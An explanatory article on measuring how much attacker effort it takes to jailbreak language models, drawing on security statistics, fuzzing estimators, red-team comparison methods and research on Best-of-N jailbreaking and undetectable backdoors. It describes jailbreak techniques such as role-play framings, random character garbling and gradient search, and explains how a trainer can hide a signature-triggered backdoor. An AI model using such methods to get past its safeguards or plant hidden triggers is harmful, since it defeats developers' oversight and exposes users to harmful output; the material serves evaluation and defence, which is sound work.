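# Attacker effort as a measure of how easily AI models can be made to break their rules

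## What attacker effort measures

Attacker effort is the amount of work, computation or money that someone spends on an AI model before it first breaks its developer's rules. Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, train them to refuse certain requests, such as detailed help with a biological weapon. A violation is an output or action that the developer has ruled out. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model produce a violation it would otherwise refuse. In many early jailbreaks, the user asked the model to role-play a character without restrictions. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry, though studies set the threshold differently. Developers try to find these failures first through red-teaming,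 in which people or programs attack the model with permission. Many also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model or probe that screens inputs, outputs or internal activity for harmful content, so an attacker has to get past both the model's own refusals and the classifier.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak as a short procedure. The attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful request P that the model would refuse, and the model answers the resulting prompt, T(P). A judge then compares the answer with P and returns "true" if the answer fulfils P. The judge uses P because T may disguise the request beyond recognition. An answer that fits T(P) but doesn't help with P therefore counts as a failed attack.

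### Attack surface and violating set

There are far too many possible transformations for anyone to try them all, so it helps to separate what an attacker could send from what would work. Software security calls the first of these the attack surface. Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a program by counting "attack opportunities" instead of bugs in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues turned the count into a systematic method in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (2007), and Manadhata and Wing published the metric in a journal as *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). The 2007 version has three parts: the routines through which data enters or leaves the program, the channels an attacker can connect to, and the stored data that the attacker and the program share. Each item's weight is the damage an attacker could do with it divided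 by the effort of getting the access rights to use it. A routine that runs with full administrator rights therefore weighs more than one that runs with ordinary rights.

"Effort" in that ratio means only the work of gaining access, not the work of finding a flaw once inside. Manadhata and colleagues state that a system can have a large attack surface but few vulnerabilities.

For a language model, the attack surface is all the inputs through which an attacker can influence the system. These include typed messages, uploaded images and files, and the web pages and tool results that an agent reads. The violating set is the part of the attack surface that produces violations. The effective attack surface is the part of the violating set that a given attacker can reach with a given method, access and budget. Adding a file-upload button enlarges the attack surface, but the violating set grows only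 if some file can produce a violation, and the effective attack surface grows only for attackers who can find such a file.

### The work factor

Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by its work factor, the amount of work needed to break it. A four-letter password has 26^4, or 456,976, possible values. Trying them all would take a person at a keyboard a long time, but a computer making a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks. It argues that developers should aim to make attacks require more effort than realistic attackers can put in, because perfect robustness is the wrong goal.

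The password calculation is easy because the designer knows that exactly one value is right. Nobody knows how many inputs would make a language model break its rules. Even in cryptography, the true work factor (the least work any possible method would need) usually can't be determined, because it covers methods that no one has invented yet. Cryptographers instead use the historical work factor, which is the work needed by the best method known at a given date. It drops whenever someone finds a better method.

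Every effort figure for a language model reflects only the attacks tried so far. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort needed to break the model. If a test ends without success, the result is censored, meaning the testers know only that their own method needs more effort than they used, and another method might succeed with less.

### Probability per attempt

The search method is the procedure an attacker uses to choose what to try next. In the simplest model, attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p. The first success then takes 1/p attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. The chance of success reaches one half after 69 attempts, and 37% of attackers will still not have succeeded after 100. If each attempt takes effort c, the expected effort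 is c/p.

The meaning of p depends on the method. Let q(x) be the probability that the method proposes input x. Then p is the sum of q(x) over the inputs in the violating set. An attacker who draws inputs uniformly from the attack surface gives every input the same q(x), so p equals the size of the violating set divided by the size of the surface. In that case, effort measures how common working attacks are. Real attackers concentrate on inputs that look promising, and for them 1/p measures how well the method suits the model.

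*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an extreme case. A program takes one kilobyte of input, which allows 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. Suppose that a googol of them, 10^100, make the program misbehave. The probability p that a random input is one of these is then about 10^−2,300, so a tester who tried a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one.

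Feedback can also make attack costs differ greatly between models with the same number of working attacks. Suppose models A and B each charge one cent per query. An attacker puts a six-word opening in front of a harmful request and has ten candidates for each word, which makes a million possible openings. Exactly one works on each model. Model A gives the same refusal to every other opening, so the attacker can only guess. In that case p is one in a million and the expected cost is $10,000, or about half that if the attacker never repeats a guess. Model B also refuses, but its interface displays the probability that it would have complied, which rises with each correct word. The attacker can try all ten candidates for the first word, keep the best, and move on to the second. Sixty queries are enough, and they cost 60 cents.

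The violating sets of A and B are equal in size, but A costs more than 16,000 times as much to break. An attacker with ten dollars will certainly break B and has about one chance in a thousand against A. A third model, C, might refuse as flatly as A but have a hundred working openings. Breaking C would cost $100 on average, over 160 times as much as breaking B, even though C has a hundred times as many openings.

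The attack on B is adaptive, meaning that it changes in response to the target's behavior. A static attack, which sends a fixed list of inputs regardless of the responses, would gain nothing from the displayed number. Codebreakers have long exploited the same effect. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, too many to try one by one, but tests that each rule out half of the remaining keys would find the right one in about 88 steps. Some jailbreak methods read a model's word probabilities or its gradients, the internal quantities that indicate how a change to the input would change the output. Xu and colleagues similarly attribute the success of these methods to informative signals that make the search efficient.

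However, more access to a model does not always reduce the effort an attack takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three methods against the same open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same violating set, and measured the average computation per request at which each method had succeeded on half of the requests. A gradient-based method, which needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), took about 400 trillion arithmetic operations. It tests 128 candidate changes at every step, which takes a lot of computation. A method in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal took about 39 trillion. A set of ready-made templates took about 23 trillion, roughly one-seventeenth of the gradient-based method's total.

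### Units of effort

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. This rate can hide large differences in effort. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, one model agrees to write a defamatory article on the first attempt and another on the tenth, but both score 100% with a budget of ten queries. Xu and colleagues add that an attack with a high success rate may not reproduce consistently, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses. Reporting effort directly reveals the differences in effort that the success rate can hide, but the result then depends on the unit used to measure effort.

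| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Inputs sent to the target model | Their length and price, and all work done between them |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Arithmetic by the models involved in the attack | Human thought, and obstacles such as account bans |
| Dollars | Purchases at current prices | Unpaid labour, and access that is not for sale |
| Expert hours | Working time of the attackers | Differences in skill, and computation that runs unattended |
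| Calendar time | Days from start to first success | Team size, and how much of the period was work |

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure effort in FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, because the count does not change with the hardware or with how efficiently someone runs it. FLOPs also put a gradient step and a call to a helper model on the same scale. They can be converted to energy, hours on a graphics processor or dollars, using factors that depend on the hardware or the contract. In their experiments, one run of the gradient-based method, with up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests, took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of one dollar an hour, that is 1.5 to 5 cents per request.

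The figure of a few cents covers only running a method that already exists. It leaves out the months of skilled work researchers spent inventing the method, which the next attacker doesn't have to repeat because the code is public. The omission is even clearer with the templates, since a count of FLOPs leaves out the work of thinking up the role-play framings and encodings. Expert hours do include time spent thinking, but an hour from a specialist who has broken a dozen models is worth more than an hour from a newcomer, and good tools reduce the hours both need. If a universal jailbreak costs $50,000 to develop and then serves a thousand requests, the first violation costs $50,000 and the average one $50. Attacker effort is the larger number, because it measures spending before the first success.

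Access to the weights is even harder to express in these units. An attacker who has the weights can run the model privately, without a provider who limits queries or closes suspicious accounts, and can retrain it as well as prompt it. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model, so that their evaluation covers only jailbreaks that come from the model's own behaviour. This is reasonable for a chatbot behind a company's interface. For a model whose weights anyone can download, an effort estimate that makes the same assumption is a poor guide to the easiest way to make the model break its rules.

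### The dispute over the size of the violating set

People want effort figures partly because they disagree about how many inputs can still make a model break its rules after safety training. Some expect few, because they think refusal training generalises to inputs the model has never seen. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacks that succeeded against it, would then also block attacks it was not trained on. Others think the input space is so vast that training will miss many of these inputs. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Quintin Pope have argued over a related question, whether the habits of computer security suit AI at all, and their reasons bear on this one.

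Yudkowsky takes the phrase "security mindset" from the security technologist Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalled an ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post, and remarked that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote down. Yudkowsky calls imagining such abuses and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia", and thinks it is the easier half of the skill. An ordinary paranoid hides the file of users' passwords, then encrypts it, then hides the key. The deeper half is designing a system that relies on fewer assumptions. Such a designer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a password against but cannot reverse, so a thief who reads the file still cannot log in. Adding more hidden keys helps much less than it seems to, because an attacker who has found two of them has probably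 found a way around the whole scheme.

He argues for expecting trouble through the dialogue's security expert, who says the adversary matters less than the optimisation. Some process is selecting for strange states, and it can search regions that the designers failed to imagine. The expert concedes that a system with no misbehaviour in it would be safe from any attacker, however clever. The googol of bad inputs is a supposition, and the dialogue concerns ordinary software and hypothetical advanced AI, with no measurements of trained language models. According to the dialogue, the security mindset gives the defender only "a chance that your system takes longer than 24 hours to break."

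Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that machine learning is unlike other fields and that intuitions from security are misleading there. Swapping two nearby layers of a language model does little damage, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Larger models learn faster and are more robust, while larger software systems are not usually more secure. His main argument is that attackers adapt to security measures, so one that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none. The training process does not adapt to defeat a training technique, so one that gives an AI good values 99% of the time continues to work that often.

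Pope does not extend this argument to jailbreaks. He grants that users optimise their inputs against a deployed model, and that ChatGPT, though reliable in the vast majority of ordinary conversations, "quickly fails against a clever prompter." But he denies that this makes the model's values bad. He argues that enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make any human act badly, that what matters is whether a person or an AI steers towards such conditions or away from them, and that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself.

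Pope and Yudkowsky are therefore closer on jailbreaks than their general disagreement suggests. Both expect a determined attacker to succeed where random or ordinary use would not, and neither would be surprised if an attack took little effort. They disagree about what this implies. Pope thinks a model that is easy to jailbreak can still have good values, while Yudkowsky thinks a system that is safe only until something searches hard enough is badly designed.

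A high effort figure doesn't show how many inputs make a model break its rules. A model with few such inputs can take as much effort to break today as one with many that are well hidden. As attackers' search methods improve, the first model should stay hard to break because there is little more to find, while each real advance should reduce the effort needed to break the second, as the displayed score did for model B.

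## What a failed search can prove

A failed search is some evidence that a model is hard to break, because a model that breaks easily would probably have broken during the test. Statisticians and software engineers worked out how strong such evidence is long before anyone attacked a language model. Its strength depends on how the tester chose the inputs and on whether the system has a few frequent faults or many rare ones.

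### The rule of three

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n failures wants to know how large p could be before that result would be surprising, say with a chance below 5%. That limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

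If n independent attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 failures the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same arithmetic works for dollars or working hours if each dollar or hour has the same chance of producing a success.

If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that each attempt has less than about a 0.3% chance of success. At a 0.3% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 5%, the tester has to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will.

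The limit also applies only to the tester's own search method. A tester who tries 3,000 random openings on model B will almost certainly fail, and can correctly conclude that random guessing works less than 0.1% of the time. But an attacker who reads the probability that B displays needs only 60 queries.

### Failure-free hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied the same problem for software that controls aircraft and industrial plants. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked how long a program would have to run without failing to justify believing that it met such a requirement.

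Their method is Bayesian: an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. Let the program fail at an unknown constant rate λ per hour, so that it survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). An observer with no relevant knowledge treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, that observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over this density gives

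P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. It would need 9,000 hours without failure to have a 90% chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of running for another billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

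An observer who starts with some confidence in the program needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. In one of the paper's examples, the observer wants to be 50% confident that the program will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. One prior belief that leads to this result already gives the program a 46% chance of lasting that long, and a thousand hours without failure raise it to 50%.

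Strong confidence therefore has to come largely from other evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual sources are also insufficient. One is the development method's track record. If all n products made with a method have succeeded, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure, even if the new product closely resembles the old ones. Mathematical proof provides stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

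Cheaper computing has since made very long tests practical. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a twenty-year retrospective, accepts this but points out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the "test oracle" that decides if each run failed can be trusted. In jailbreak tests, the oracle is the judge that reads the model's answers. If the judge recognises only half of the violations, the chance of a recorded success is p/2, and the limit on p after n recorded failures doubles to 6/n. Running more attempts reduces the statistical uncertainty but does not correct the judge's errors.

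The 2011 article also separates evidence that failures are rare from evidence that a system has no faults at all. Good design practice and proof are relevant to the second, because design practice aims to keep faults out and proof aims to show that none exist. Similarly, a long failed search can support the claim that working attacks on a model are rare under that search method, but a claim about all methods needs some reason, drawn from how the model works, to think that the attacks are absent.

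### Many rare faults

Developers usually fix the faults they find and then test again, but this can take a long time to make a system safe. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. The program was improving, but each improvement took proportionally more testing than the last. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing them helps less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

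Brady, Anderson and Ball worked out the mathematics of this slowdown in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999). A fault that makes a random test fail with probability E survives t tests with probability e^(−Et), so a single fault disappears quickly. If E is one in a hundred, the fault has about a 0.005% chance of surviving 1,000 tests.

A large system behaves differently because it has faults of every frequency E. After t tests, the faults with E far above 1/t are almost all gone, and those with E far below 1/t rarely cause failures. Most of the remaining failures come from faults with E near 1/t, and a large system always has some of these. If the number of faults at each frequency is proportional to 1/E, then adding up E × e^(−Et) over all faults gives a total failure rate of K/t, where K is a constant that depends on the program's initial quality. Ten times as much testing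 then makes failures only ten times rarer. Brady and colleagues show that this law holds over a wide range of t, from well above the initial number of faults to well below the number of possible inputs, and that it agrees with measurements of commercial software.

They also found that concentrated testing can mislead. A team that tests one part of a program soon sees few failures there, but learns almost nothing about the other parts. A second tester with different habits who takes over the program often finds important bugs quickly. They therefore recommend that testers work in parallel rather than one after another.

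In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagined an operating system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code and a large staff, and can test for 10 million hours a year. Together, the bugs cause one failure per 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one bug in his first year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 that year, and so has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's.

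Those two figures are ten times too high. In T hours, Brian finds any given bug with probability 1 − e^(−T/1,000,000,000), which is about 1% for 10 million hours.

| Hours of testing | Different bugs found, on average | Chance of having found a given bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Paddy, one year) | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 million (Brian, one year) | 9,950 | 1% |
| 100 million (Brian, ten years) | 95,000 | 9.5% |
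| 693 million (Brian, 69 years) | 500,000 | 50% |

The correction strengthens the argument, because Brian has a 99% chance of missing Paddy's bug after a year, even though he does 10,000 times as much work. In Anderson's later paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, a defender who spends a million hours has "very little chance" of finding the attacker's bug, which agrees with the recalculated probability of 0.1%.

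Anderson considers three ways out. The first is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but this doesn't help the defender, because Paddy then needs only 100 helpers and Brian's chance of having found any particular bug is still 1%. The second is that a single repair might remove a large class of bugs, as a new compiler could remove every overflow of a certain kind. The third is that the designers could make the security-critical part small enough to check thoroughly. The second is close to what optimists expect of safety training. If training on a few hundred jailbreaks teaches a model to refuse thousands of others, the defender is no longer removing faults one at a time, and the K/t law is too pessimistic.

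The number of bugs matters even when the initial effort needed to find one is the same. A program with a single bug that takes 1,000 hours to find would at first take an attacker as long to break as Anderson's. But Brian would find that bug almost at once, and after he fixed it none would be left. In Anderson's program, a year of Brian's work lowers the failure rate by only 1%.

### Estimating the unseen from repeated finds

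Testers can tell these two programs apart by continuing to search after the first success, but not by how long the first success took. In the one-bug program they keep finding the same bug, while in the other they hardly ever find the same one twice.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this observation into an estimator while breaking the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts for software testers. If n finds are sorted into types and f₁ of those types appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next find will be of a new type is f₁/n. If one of the n finds is picked at random and set aside, the chance that its type is missing from the other n − 1 is exactly f₁/n, so this share indicates how often one more find adds a new type.

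For example, a red team might collect 200 successful attacks on a model and sort them by technique. If only 2 techniques appear exactly once, the next successful attack has about a 1% chance of using a new technique. If 80 appear exactly once, the chance is about 40%, and the team has not found most of the techniques that work.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapted the estimator to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates test inputs automatically. He treats inputs as sampled animals and the behaviours they cause as species. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species from the rare ones they have seen, and Böhme proposes using rare behaviours in the same way to estimate what a fuzzer has missed. This makes even a search that finds no vulnerability informative, because the tester can count types of ordinary behaviour, such as the path each input takes through the code. After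 such a search, an input that exposed an error would count as a new type, so the chance that the next input exposes an error is no greater than the chance that it causes a new type of behaviour. Böhme tested the method on six security-critical programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

Estimating the chance of unseen behaviour from the types seen exactly once only works if answers are sorted into detailed types. If a tester sends a language model 10,000 harmful requests and files every answer under "refusal", no type appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of unseen behaviour is zero. By the rule of three, the attack success rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no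 estimator of the chance of an unseen type is reliable, relative to the true value, for every possible distribution of types.

The estimate also covers only what the search method can find. Böhme compares this to a net that misses every animal smaller than its mesh. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the resulting assurance to attackers who have similar or fewer resources and use a similar or less efficient fuzzer. If red-teamers all learned from the same published jailbreaks, they will keep finding the same attacks and f₁/n will be low, even if a newcomer with other ideas would quickly find something new.

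Adaptive search causes a further error. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and build the next inputs from them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. The search might have to run orders of magnitude longer than estimated before the true risk falls to the tester's chosen level. In the attack on model B, the first query has a one-in-a-million chance of being the working opening, but once the attacker knows five of the six words, each guess at the last has a one-in-ten chance or better. Fifty failed queries would look like strong evidence of safety even though the attacker was at most ten queries from success.

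Good–Turing can also overestimate the chance of finding something new when one discovery brings many others with it. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth test enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They propose counting the tests that contain such an element instead of the elements themselves. Only 3 of the 100 tests do, so the estimate becomes 3%. On real programs, a tester who relied on the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. Similarly, if a red team finds one jailbreak that works on thirty requests, counting it as thirty discoveries would make the unexplored space look larger than the evidence supports.

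### Comparing two teams

Capture–recapture, another method from ecology, uses the overlap between two independent searches. An ecologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later sees how many of a second catch have marks. For red teams, let the first team find n₁ vulnerabilities and the second n₂, with m in common. If the second team is equally likely to find every vulnerability, the share of the first team's finds that it rediscovers, m/n₁, should be close to the share of all N vulnerabilities that it finds, n₂/N. Rearranging gives

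N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If the teams find 20 and 15 vulnerabilities with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25 different ones, so about 5 remain. If they have only 1 in common, the estimated total is 300. They have found 34 of those, so about 266 remain. Each team's count is the same in both cases, so the difference only shows when their finds are compared. The estimate is very rough when the overlap is small. In the second case, one more shared find would halve it to 150.

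The estimate is too low when both teams tend to try the same kinds of attack. For example, a model might have 300 vulnerabilities, of which 30 involve familiar tricks such as role-play, and both teams might try only those tricks. If one team finds 20 vulnerabilities and the other finds 15, they should have about 20 × 15 / 30 = 10 in common. The formula then gives 30, which is the correct number for familiar tricks but only a tenth of the true total.

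Teams that never share an idea can also find too many of the same vulnerabilities, because some are easier to find than others. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs written by separate teams as backups for one another. The programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a backup adds less safety than it would if the failures were independent. Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If one team tests only images and the other only text, they will find almost none of the same vulnerabilities, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total number.

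Adaptive search can make the estimate too high or too low. A team that finds one working attack usually tries variations on it, so many of its finds are similar. Two teams that start from the same published jailbreak will find many of the same attacks and underestimate the total. If they start from different jailbreaks, each may thoroughly search a different small area, and they will overestimate the total because they have no finds in common.

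The teams also have to decide when two attacks count as the same. Their findings will almost never overlap if every wording counts separately, even on a model with a single weakness, but will overlap often if all role-play counts as one vulnerability. Both estimators therefore measure the number or frequency of attack types, and neither directly measures the size of the violating set, which consists of individual inputs.

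### Prompts that must exist

Some theoretical results show that a successful attack exists, even if nobody has found it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare but doesn't eliminate it, some prompt will bring it back.

Their framework treats the model's output distribution P as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

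P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

The weight α is the share of the bad part, P₋, before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence gets a score from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness, and the bad part's average score must be negative. The bad part must also stay distinguishable from the other part, P₊. When sentences come from the bad part, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must on average exceed a fixed amount β.

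An attacker can then write a prompt in the style of the bad part. Each sentence tends to increase the bad part's weight in the model's prediction of what comes next. The odds of the bad part start at α/(1 − α), and their logarithm grows on average by at least β per sentence, so they become even after at most about ln(1/α)/β sentences. When β is 1, that is about 14 sentences if α is one in a million and about 28 if α is one in a trillion, so making the bad behaviour a million times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt.

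Safety training may also change β. In experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues saw preliminary signs that training on human ratings makes undesired behaviour more distinguishable. If training reduced α from 1% to 0.01% but doubled β, the formula would give the same prompt length as before.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Language models normally give every possible text some probability above zero, which makes any violation possible in a weak sense but doesn't imply that the model contains a coherent bad part that remains distinguishable sentence after sentence. The score is also an average over sentences, and a hostile tone is much easier to produce than correct instructions for making a weapon. Real models accept only a limited length of text, and a separate safeguard classifier could block the prompt before the model answers.

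Where the proof's assumptions hold, a failed search can't show that no prompt would make the model break its rules. The proof also gives a method for constructing such a prompt. Wolf and colleagues used this method on real models, so these prompts aren't necessarily hard to find.

### Triggers that nobody can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a model can have triggers that no tester could feasibly find. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly adds a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's output.

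The main construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The trainer adds a hidden check to the model that changes the output only if part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. With the secret key, the trainer can alter any input slightly so that it triggers the change. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference.

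Suppose a model breaks its rules only when the input carries a signature that its trainer can produce with a secret key and that a random guess matches once in 2^256 attempts. A tester would learn little from a trillion failed guesses. By the rule of three, the tester could correctly conclude that guessing succeeds less than 3 times in a trillion, but the trainer could still trigger the model on the first try. Every ordinary input could have a version that makes the model break its rules, and no one without the key could feasibly find one.

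One construction can hide a backdoor in any machine learning model, but only from testers who cannot look inside the model. A second hides a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, and the trainer plants the backdoor by tampering with the random numbers. Both assume a dishonest trainer and a cryptographic problem that testers cannot solve. They do not imply that ordinary jailbreaks, which nobody planted, are as hard to find.

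An advance in codebreaking would undermine the signature construction only if it made forgery practical. Even then, a trainer could replace the broken signature scheme, because the construction works with any secure one. For example, a large enough quantum computer would break many signature schemes in common use, but the US post-quantum standards include schemes designed to resist one. The second construction is less flexible because it relies on more specialised problems. The security of one version depends on the difficulty of a problem related to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have studied lattice problems closely because several of the post-quantum standards also rely on them. Their failure to find an efficient solution is some evidence, though not proof, that this version is secure.

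## How success grows with repeated attempts

The simplest way to measure an attacker's chance of success per attempt, p, is to repeat the attack and count how often it succeeds. If the attack doesn't depend on the model's replies, attempts on the same request are independent, and the formulas for a fixed p apply. They don't apply to a whole list of requests, because p differs greatly between requests. The distribution of p across the list determines how quickly the attack success rate rises with more attempts.

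### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The standard experiment comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). A program randomly garbles a harmful request by scrambling the middle letters of words, changing capitals, and swapping about 6% of the characters for their neighbours in the character code. It sends the result to the target model, and another model grades the answer. The program repeats this with new random changes until an answer counts as harmful or N attempts have failed. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and checked the flagged answers by hand. An answer counted if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

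With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models at the time. Asking once in plain wording succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack still succeeded on 52% of requests to a small Llama model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when harmful content begins to form, compared with 94% for a similar model without them. Many successes came early. A run of up to 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

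The success rates roughly followed the law

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. The natural logarithms give −log(ASR) as 0.89 and 0.25, so a hundredfold increase in attempts divided it by 3.6, which makes b about 0.28. If the law continued to hold, a million attempts would divide it by 3.6 again and bring the success rate to about 93%.

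Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the rate after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that broke most often. The researchers also suggest that the attack may eventually succeed on any request. That claim is much stronger than a forecast over a tenfold increase in attempts, and whether it holds depends on the hardest requests.

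### Why progress slows

If every request had a 1% chance of getting a model to break its rules on each attempt, only about 0.004% of requests would not have succeeded after 1,000 attempts. In practice, the success rate levels off much sooner because the easy requests succeed first and leave the hard ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern in a forecasting method called SABER.

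SABER gives each request its own success probability θ, which stays the same on every attempt. The request then survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Across requests, θ follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1). When α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, which means that many requests are very hard to break. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, which for large N is approximately

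unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. As with software faults that survive testing, the requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with θ below about 1/N. Their share is roughly proportional to N^(−α), so α measures how rare the very hard requests are.

When α is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the share of requests that remain unbroken. Cutting that share to a tenth takes about 2,150 times as many attempts (10^(1/0.3)). If 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts each, 15% are unbroken after 1,000, and reaching 3% takes about 215,000. With an α of 1, reaching 3% would take only 1,000.

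To estimate α and β, a tester makes n attempts on each request and finds the values that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. To forecast the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, the tester multiplies the share unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α. A simpler baseline uses each request's observed success rate as its true probability. If a request survives 100 attempts, the baseline predicts that it will never break, even though more attempts might break it. SABER uses the pattern across all the requests to estimate how many of the survivors would break later.

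Feng and colleagues compared SABER with the baseline on the 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. They collected 10,000 real attempts per request in each of the 12 combinations, so they could check the predictions against measured success rates. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. In one case, which used random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, SABER predicted 89.4% and the baseline 77.2%, while the true rate was 92.6%.

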